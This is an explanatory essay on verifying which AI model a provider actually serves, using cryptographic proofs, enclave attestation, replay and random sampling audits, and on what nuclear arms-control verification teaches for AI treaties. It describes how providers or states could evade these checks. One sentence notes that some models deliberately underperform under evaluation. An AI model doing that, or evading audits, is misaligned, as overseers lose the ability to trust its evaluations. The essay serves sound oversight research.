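A language model works in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves each layer's computation separately. Each proof contains a hash of the layer's input and a hash of its output. One layer's output hash must match the next layer's input hash, so a provider can't splice in results from a different calculation. The commitment to the weights is a tree of hashes, like the one proposed for North Korea's sites, so each proof can show that the layer used the weights in its own branch.

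These proofs are slow to produce. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on a text of only 16 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the well-known zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-weight model, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues report 803 seconds per run for a 13-billion-weight model. They cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, assuming every token needs a separate proof. That estimate is probably too high, because a single run over the finished answer gives the model's prediction at every position. But even a few minutes of proving per answer would be far too much for a service with millions of users.

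Faster methods give up some security or secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the provider commit to all the intermediate numbers, which takes 6 milliseconds, and later reveal only those along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds. The method's security depends on the assumption that different models produce distinguishable numbers, which is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee. The proof also has to include some of the weights, so each check reveals a little of the secret model.

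Earlier systems prove the calculation for a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers. That version sometimes disagrees with the one the provider runs, and then even an honest provider can't produce a proof. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lets the provider run the model as usual while recording its intermediate results, then prove that randomly chosen blocks of the calculation were right to within rounding error. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, this took 450 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). Song lists as unfinished the argument that this faster version of the system is zero-knowledge, the property that would matter most to a provider with secret weights.

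The number of samples depends on how much wrong computation the user will tolerate. If a share σ of the blocks is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)^k.

Song's default setting has three pools of 105 samples and rejects an answer if half the work in a pool is wrong. The chance that the samples in a pool all miss the wrong work is 2^−105. It has to be this small because the provider's own data determine which blocks the system samples, so a cheating provider can keep altering the data in the hope that the samples miss the wrong work. Even after 2^64 attempts, the chance of escaping detection is about 2^−41, or one in two trillion.

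A tolerance of one half is generous, and Song concedes that a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. The argument for accepting it is that most realistic cheating is cruder. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong, and mixing two models within one answer requires keeping both loaded. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving.

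### Letting the chip vouch for the model

Some processors can run a program in an isolated, encrypted area called an enclave and sign a statement of what the program is. This signed statement is an attestation, and the signing key comes from the chip's maker. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it as follows:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the provider compresses it there. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed copy.
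2. The auditor loads an encrypted test into an enclave and the provider loads the encrypted weights. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with the hashes of the weights and the test.
3. When a user sends a request, an enclave loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. It returns the answer with a signed statement linking the model, the request, the answer and the score.

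In step 2, the auditor does not see the model's weights, and the provider does not see the test questions. A provider that had seen the questions could train the model to answer them.

The prototype ran on Amazon's servers without a GPU and wrote about 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on a GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but by its own prices that is the ratio for the ordinary processor.

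Newer GPUs have a secure mode that slows models down much less. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights in this mode and lost 15% of the speed with one request at a time and under 3% with 64 at once. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the mode did not work across several GPUs, which larger models need.

Attestation requires the user to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack several of the enclaves it relies on. Song also objects that the method ties a provider to particular chips and excludes others, such as Google's. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which signature to believe. But the weights would then be in several kinds of enclave, and a flaw in any one of them could leak the weights. This would give the user more confidence but increase the provider's risk,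 the same conflict that arises between equipment authentication and certification in warhead inspections.

An audit of a compressed model may miss dangerous abilities, because the full model may be able to do things that the compressed copy can't. The procedure would still let a provider audit the compressed copy and sell the full model, on the grounds that one approximates the other. The prototype tested a heavily compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 51.4% on the multiple-choice exam, while a much less compressed version on the GPU scored 58.9%.

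### Replaying the answer

A checker who has the weights can do without both proofs and special chips. Karvonen and colleagues make the model's randomness repeatable. A language model gives every possible next token a score and then chooses partly by chance. The computer generates that chance from a starting number called the seed, so two machines with the same seed draw the same random numbers. The check works like this:

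1. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, and the provider returns an answer.
2. The checker runs the audited model once over the request and the whole answer, and gets the model's scores at each position.
3. At each position, the checker adds the random numbers to the scores and finds the token with the highest total. This is the token the audited model should have chosen.
4. If the provider's token is different, the checker records how far its total fell short, and averages the shortfalls over many tokens.

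Suppose the model scores one word 5.0 and another 4.6, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 5.3 and 5.1, so the model should choose the first word. If the answer contains the second, the shortfall is 0.2. Rounding changes the totals only slightly, so an honest provider will return the wrong word only when two totals nearly tie.

Over 98% of the tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the genuine model almost perfectly from one with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs of one model came from two types of GPU, the resulting variation hid a small increase in the randomness setting.

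Karvonen and colleagues also tested a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers, which revealed 4-bit compression from two tokens. But the provider has to compute and send the fingerprints, and it could write the answer with another model, then run the audited model over the finished text to produce a valid fingerprint.

Replaying demands almost nothing of the provider, but the checker needs a copy of the weights. If the model is secret, the checker must be an auditor whom the provider trusts with them. Song notes that an ordinary customer of such a model lacks the weights, the hidden parts of the request and usually the seed.

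### How many answers to check

An auditor can't check every answer but can pick some at random. Suppose a provider sends 5% of requests to another model and each check of a switched request reveals the switch. The chance that 60 random checks all miss it is

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

or about 5%. Ninety checks would reduce it to 1%. These figures are the same whether the provider handles a thousand requests a day or a billion. If the provider switched only 1% of requests, the auditor would need about 300 checks to keep the chance of a miss at 5%.

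A less reliable check weakens the result. If each check detected a switched answer only half the time, 60 checks would miss the switch 22% of the time.

The provider also must not be able to tell which requests the auditor will check. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, in which case all 60 checks would pass. It would be safer for the provider to record its answers before the auditor chooses which to check, just as the Princeton inspector assigns the detectors after the host has preloaded them. However, the auditor would then read users' real conversations. Random sampling of all traffic would also probably miss a switch that affected only one customer. If that customer sent one request in 10,000, 60 random checks would have about a 0.6% chance of including any of their requests.

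Outsiders who see only a model's answers have much weaker checks. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their compressed versions, and it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical test also did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed model.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a better method for models whose weights are public. The auditor runs a separate copy of the claimed model and calculates how improbable each answer would be from that model. The auditor then adjusts for the provider's general settings, which affect all the answers together, and counts the answers that are still far too improbable. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, not counting a few minutes of GPU time. Across 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most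 7%.

The table shows the chance of catching a provider with 200 requests when the claimed model is Qwen3.8-27B. The second column assumes that every check of a switched request reveals the switch. The other columns are results from Mei and colleagues.

| Share of requests switched | Perfect check | Another company's model, short answers | Previous release, short answers | Previous release from its developer's platform, long answers |
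|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 76% | 9% | 0% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 25% | over 99.9% | 100% | 73% | 7% |

Doubling the number of requests helped in most cases but not in the last column. This is a problem for auditors because a provider could easily keep serving an old release after they had tested a new one, and the two might differ in exactly what the audit covered.

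### Weights alone, or the whole service?

Even if one of these methods showed that the audited weights had produced every answer, users would still be interacting with more than the weights. A commercial chatbot usually adds hidden instructions (the system prompt), filters that screen requests and answers, and tools such as web search. Some of these may be missing from the API, the separate interface developers use to build their own products.

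A dispute before the American midterm elections depended on this difference. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The report drew on a study of seven chatbots and search tools by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that the share for Anthropic's Claude was one in three.

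According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers had done part of their research through the API. The testers said they had separately compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable.

Both statements could be true, because the API might lack safeguards that make little difference to answers about registration deadlines. How much weight "comparable" deserves also depends on how many answers the testers compared. If the web version's safeguards reduced the error rate from 33% to 25%, the testers would need about 500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

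Comparing weights would not have settled the matter, since the same weights could have produced both sets of answers. Proof News found in 2024 that companies' chatbots and APIs used the same models but sometimes gave quite different answers, because the companies had added safeguards to the chatbots. Anthropic reported that in its tests on the midterms, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of the questions, so their answers would have depended partly on what the search returned that day. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. An audit done before that change would not describe the later service, even if the weights were the same.

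The methods differ in how much of the service they cover. Song's commitment includes the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens, so a provider could not change them without publishing a new one. It covers separate filter models only if the provider commits to those too, and it can't guarantee that search results are true. An enclave could cover the instructions and filters if the provider ran them inside it.

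A statistical test can flag a model because its instructions differ, without showing what has changed. Mei and colleagues tested one service that openly adds its own system prompt to the claimed model. Their method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. These flags are false alarms for a user who wants the audited weights, but correct for one who wants the service that the auditors tested.

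Auditors could avoid some of this confusion by listing everything they tested, including the weights, compression, instructions, filters and tools, with a hash for each. The provider would publish new hashes whenever it changed something, and the auditors could decide whether to test again. Short items such as the instructions would need random padding, as the punched cards did. The comparison would still depend on the audit, as warhead comparisons depend on the first reference item. Some models deliberately do worse under evaluation, and their hashes would still match.

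## Which lessons carry over to agreements that limit AI?

An auditor who confirms that a company runs the model it declared has verified one claim about one model. An agreement to limit AI would bind rival governments or companies that suspect one another of cheating. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. Each country would want to know that the other's declared runs are what they seem and that it has no undeclared runs above the threshold.

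Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and James McKeon, who both come from nuclear weapons policy, argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that missing technology sometimes held back nuclear verification but the main obstacles were political. They expect the same with AI. The Trilateral Initiative, which ended for lack of political interest, fits their account. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, instead credits nuclear agreements largely to the tools that let adversaries check each other's promises. That seems too strong for warheads, since the treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers.

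The test-ban talks of 1963, which Daley describes, support both views. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so on-site inspections were needed. Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, but no instrument could show how many were enough. Suppose a country had 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three visits chosen at random would have a 6% chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious tremors, but the two governments were still bargaining over how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

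### Does the nuclear comparison help?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that compare AI with nuclear weapons. The comparison is attractive because bitter rivals have verified limits on weapons before. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile.

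Critics think the comparison distorts policy. Rebecca Gibbons makes that case in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology. Panda and the political scientist Christopher LaRoche also criticized the analogy in a Foreign Affairs essay, and in a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. But Panda and McKeon regard verification as one area where nuclear experience offers useful guidance.

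*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. This is a serious problem for rules that limit a model's capabilities, but much less serious for rules that limit computation, because chips and power stations are physical objects. However, a limit on computation may miss the danger it is meant to prevent, and inspections would not reveal that.

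Daley's objection is about motive. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. A leader in AI that expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to warn its rival about what it is training. Daley therefore calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Nuclear history can help with how to check an agreement, but it is no assurance that anyone will want one.

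Panda and McKeon also criticise AI researchers for mixing up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country isn't using its civilian nuclear industry to make weapons, while rival states check each other under arms control treaties. An AI agreement might need both, with a regulator inspecting companies' data centres and each government checking that the other's regulator is honest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight proposals for AI agreements, leaves out the checks between governments.

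### Where to set the limit

Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)", and proposals to limit AI already differ on such details. Four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, but one sets the limit at 10^24, another at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

The limit decides how small a hidden cluster the inspectors have to find. Researchers usually count in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If the chips reach 40% of that during training, the time needed to break the limit is

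limit / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 4 weeks | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Inspectors could concentrate on very large sites if the limit were 10^27 operations. If it were 10^24, 100 chips in a shipping container could exceed the limit within a year, and a cluster of 10,000 would need three days, so monthly visits would come too late.

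The limit that is easier to enforce also permits the most powerful models. It may become inadequate over time, because better training methods keep reducing the computation a given ability requires. The agreement would also need a rule for when two runs count as one. Otherwise, a developer could stop just short of the limit and continue the same training under another name.

### Letting the inspector choose at random

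The AI counterpart of the Princeton inspector's late choice would be for a data centre to commit to an hourly record of every chip's activity before inspectors choose which records to open.

Suppose a state declares 500,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for four weeks to train a model past a limit of 10^25. The forbidden work takes up this share of the year's chip-hours:

(10,000 / 500,000) × (29 / 365) ≈ 0.0016.

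If a large training run accounts for 0.16% of the records, inspectors who open k records at random miss it with a probability of (1 − 0.0016)^k. Opening about 1,900 of the more than four billion records would therefore give them a 95% chance of catching it. The method works because a large training run has to occupy many chips for a long time, whereas a single underground explosion leaves evidence in only one place.

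Choosing at random what to inspect carries over well if the records are honest. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result, but a cheat might design code and data to pass a partial rerun. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tests for such forgeries among the problems still to solve. Sampling would also miss undeclared chips, which have no records to check.

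### Equipment that both sides can examine

This lesson is harder to apply to AI. The warhead researchers moved towards simple equipment, such as bubble detectors, a circuit of 500 parts and a processor from the 1970s. The best source of information about an AI training run is the AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors and which one of the rivals may have designed.

Baker and colleagues expect security features built into the chips to give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe difficulties. Nobody can yet reliably scan a chip to confirm that it matches its published design. As an alternative, they propose attaching separate devices that both sides have vetted. Some would intercept the data passing between chips, and others would measure physical quantities such as power use. The two sides could check these devices by dismantling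 samples, as Kowitt and colleagues propose for their circuit.

A power meter is the closest to a bubble detector in simplicity, but it measures how hard the chips are working and reveals very little about what they are working on. Inspectors would compare the reading with the power that the declared work should need. At a 100 MW site with about 100,000 chips, a 5% error in that estimate could hide 5,000 chips doing undeclared work. Those chips could perform 10^24 operations in six days or 10^25 in two months, but would need 16 years to perform 10^27. A power meter could therefore be good enough to enforce a limit of 10^27 operations but nearly useless for a limit of 10^24.

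Secrecy is also less likely to last than with warheads. Daley argues that better AI analysis would help inspectors both detect violations and infer more about a rival's methods from the same records. The leaks in the photon and neutron schemes depend on physics that both sides can calculate beforehand. A log that looks harmless when the parties sign might be enough to uncover trade secrets with software available three years later, which is a reason to destroy records soon after each check.

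### Trials before a treaty

Panda and McKeon urge researchers to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. As a precedent, they cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests, but ratified it only in 1990, after the experiment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for similar ambition with AI.

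Successful trials do not always lead to treaties. No agreement on confirming warheads followed the Black Sea experiment of 1989. But a trial can shorten the delay before an agreement if politics change, and with AI that delay could be long. Baker and colleagues expect that the chip features and attached devices could still be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. The Princeton group proposed its protocol in 2012 and still has not tried it on plutonium. New generations of AI chips appear every 12 to 18 months, so equipment designed for one generation could be obsolete before both sides approve it.

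The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends hardware test sites, prize competitions and one fully verifiable data centre. Baker and colleagues want pilot projects in which a team tries to cheat. Either plan could start inside one country. For talks with China, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest exchange of technical practices to an arms-control-style deal. They also want technical experts alongside senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

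Starting with limited verification has worked before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But the weaker systems missed violations. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite IAEA inspections, and governments responded by strengthening them. With AI, a first failure might do more harm or be harder to notice.

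### Chips that nobody declared

Iraq's case also shows why inspectors have to separate checks on declared items from the search for undeclared ones. The IAEA's system concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Baker found that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The stronger systems that followed have no known major failures, but undetected violations would not appear in that record.

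Baker and colleagues' plan for AI separates checks on declared computing from checks for undeclared computing. The second set has to establish that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that no state has hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. Warhead inspectors face the same problem when a state leaves warheads out of its stockpile declaration, but data centres are easier to see than warheads in a warehouse.

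The largest data centres can be identified by their cooling equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this becomes harder as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a small building. At 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles what a hospital or hotel has on its roof. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

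That result is thin evidence, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and it may overstate what inspectors can do. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI says it may miss obscure data centres altogether, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. The two figures probably describe different tasks, since recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than knowing which building to photograph.

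Counting chips gives another check, much as plutonium accounting does for warheads. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 22% untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce that to about a million chips, still enough to fill a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. The margin of error is wider than for plutonium, but the chip figures come only from public sources, not government records. A treaty could improve them by requiring sales records from the few companies involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory they use.

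A state trying to hide a site would have more options. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Monitoring the electricity grid would help, but Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks and whistleblowers as highly feasible within a year, and Baker and colleagues also count human sources among the methods closest to ready.

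*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a hidden data centre is more likely to be underground or disguised on land than on the seabed. It considers an underwater site with 100,000 chips. Power and cooling would be manageable, and heat sensors would probably not detect the site in deep or rough water, but maintenance would be difficult. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected interruptions occurred about every three hours. If interruptions increased in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and workers could not easily reach a sealed capsule to replace a faulty cable. Building the site would also require specialised ships that other governments could track, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables.

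Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties track every new chip from the factory, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. A cheat's hidden chips would then become less useful as they wear out and fall behind newer ones, whereas plutonium remains usable for generations. But as training methods improve, the same chips can produce a more capable model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls.
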